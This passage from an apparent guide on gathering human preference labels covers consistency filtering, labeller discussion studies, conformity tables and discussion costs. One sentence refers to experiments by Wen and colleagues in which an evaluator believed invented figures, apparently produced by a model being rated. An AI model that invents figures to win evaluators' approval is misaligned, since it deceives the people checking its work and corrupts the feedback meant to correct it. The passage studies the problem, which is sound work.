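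Removing the less consistent half makes the combined judgement stricter, because the more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the permissive ratings of inconsistent people as a bias. Alternatively, people who consider almost everything on a theme harmful may find it easier to be consistent than people who weigh each case. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering leads to better reward models.

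Suppose 60 of 100 labellers lean strict and 40 lean permissive. If 80% of the strict group but only 40% of the permissive group pass a consistency test, 48 strict and 16 permissive labellers remain, and the strict share rises from 60% to 75%. In PluriHarms, age, sex, race, politics and the other traits studied explained almost none of the inconsistency, so an employer who checked only whether the filter had changed the demographic mix would probably miss the shift in opinion. If the labels are meant to represent what people think, the employer should compare the average judgement before and after filtering.

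### Giving reasons before answering again

None of these checks involves asking labellers why they chose an answer. A reason can show that a minority view rests on something the others can verify. If Nora writes that a statistic is not in the cited report, a colleague can check the report instead of counting how many labellers agreed with her.

Drapeau and colleagues tested this idea in 2016 with a procedure called MicroTalk. Workers on Mechanical Turk first answered a question about a sentence, such as whether it stated that a person had lived in a place. Some then wrote a justification, and others read an argument for the opposite answer and could change their own. The researchers reported that reading arguments improved individual workers' accuracy by 20%. They designed the procedure for questions that most workers get wrong.

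In 2019, Chen and colleagues built Cicero, a system in which workers who disagreed could discuss a question live and reply to each other's reasoning. Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points on a similar task, compared with 6.8 for the earlier approach, and from 66.7% to 98.8% on a word game with many possible answers. Live discussion is harder to organise because both people have to be online at the same time.

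Both studies used questions with known answers. Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) also included a more subjective task, detecting sarcasm, to find out which disagreements discussion can settle. They found that whether people reached agreement depended partly on why they had disagreed and how much they discussed the case. An unresolved discussion can therefore be useful for preference data. If one person still wants a short answer and the other a detailed one after both have explained themselves, the employer can conclude that the choice is probably a matter of taste.

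The main danger of discussion is that labellers defer to the majority or to whoever sounds more certain. Suppose 20% of labellers notice an error and choose the better answer. The next table compares a discussion in which evidence persuades people with one in which they follow the majority.

| | Labellers who are right | Chance that two labellers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 20% | 68% |
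| Half of those who missed the error accept it, and one in ten who saw it gives way | 58% | 51% |
| Half of those who saw the error give way, and one in ten who missed it accepts it | 18% | 70% |

Agreement falls in the helpful discussion and rises slightly in the harmful one, so an employer can't judge a discussion by whether people end up agreeing. He can reduce the pressure to conform by collecting first answers before the discussion and hiding how many people chose each side. Scores should come from those first answers, because a labeller whose final answer counts can protect his score by giving in to the others. The reasons people give each other can also mislead, since the evaluator who believed invented figures in the experiments by Wen and colleagues could easily have passed them on to a colleague as evidence.

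Discussing every item would be expensive, so employers will usually limit discussion to disputed ones. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 comparisons, spend three minutes on each and agree on 73%. The labelling takes 100 hours in total, and having both spend another five minutes on each of the 270 disputed items adds 45 hours. But two labellers who each notice only 20% of hidden errors will both miss the error on 64% of the items that contain one. Those items look settled and are never discussed, so the employer also needs to send a sample of undisputed items to someone with enough time to check the facts.
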